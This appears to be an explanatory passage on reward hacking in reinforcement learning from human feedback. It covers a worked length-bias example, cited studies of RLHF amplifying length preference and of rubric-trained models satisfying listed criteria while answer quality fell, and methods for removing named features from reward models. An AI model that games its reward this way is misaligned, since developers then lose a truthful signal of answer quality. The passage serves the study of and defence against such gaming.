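A mistaken word label makes a classifier put some documents in the wrong class. The documents don't change, so the damage is limited to those that contain the word. But a program trained on a reward can change its behavior to produce more of whatever the reward favors.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for every 100 words, although the extra words have no value. If the answers in the training data are all between 100 and 300 words long, length can add at most one point to the difference between two answers, so the reward model ranks every correct answer in that data above every wrong one. But a language model can learn to write 1,000-word answers. A wrong one gets 5 points, while a correct answer of 200 words gets 3.

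Such effects occur in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training too long on a learned reward lowered the score from a separate model used as the standard of quality.

A model can exploit an incomplete list of features even if every item on it is sensible. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model trained on rubrics learned to meet the listed criteria while its answers got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Strong judge models preferred its answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without them. A more accurate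 judge reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the list was still incomplete.

Feature feedback can also prevent this kind of exploitation by identifying what should not count. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for relevance, the language model copied large amounts of text from its sources, and its average answer length rose from 102 to 179. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, while the share of sentence parts that the relevance model classified as error-free fell from 52 to 25 percent. People's marks on irrelevant passages had kept the model from gaining completeness points by copying. The stated reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect on color.

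Newer methods try to remove a named feature from the reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) uses responses that differ in format or style to find the internal features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features without retraining. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains a representation with one coordinate for each named attribute, such as length or confidence, and uses lengthened and shortened versions of responses to determine which direction corresponds to longer responses. In both cases, developers only have to name the unwanted feature, and the program finds where the model represents it.

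Removing one feature can make a model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this happens because reward models use several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. If length no longer affects the reward, the program being trained may learn to sound more confident instead. Ross and colleagues had used this effect deliberately to train networks that relied on different features.

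People also sometimes want longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of making rewards less dependent on length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted a longer answer. A general rule that length is irrelevant would be wrong for those requests. A reason attached to a single comparison, such as a rationale, can mark length as irrelevant in that case without ruling it out in others.
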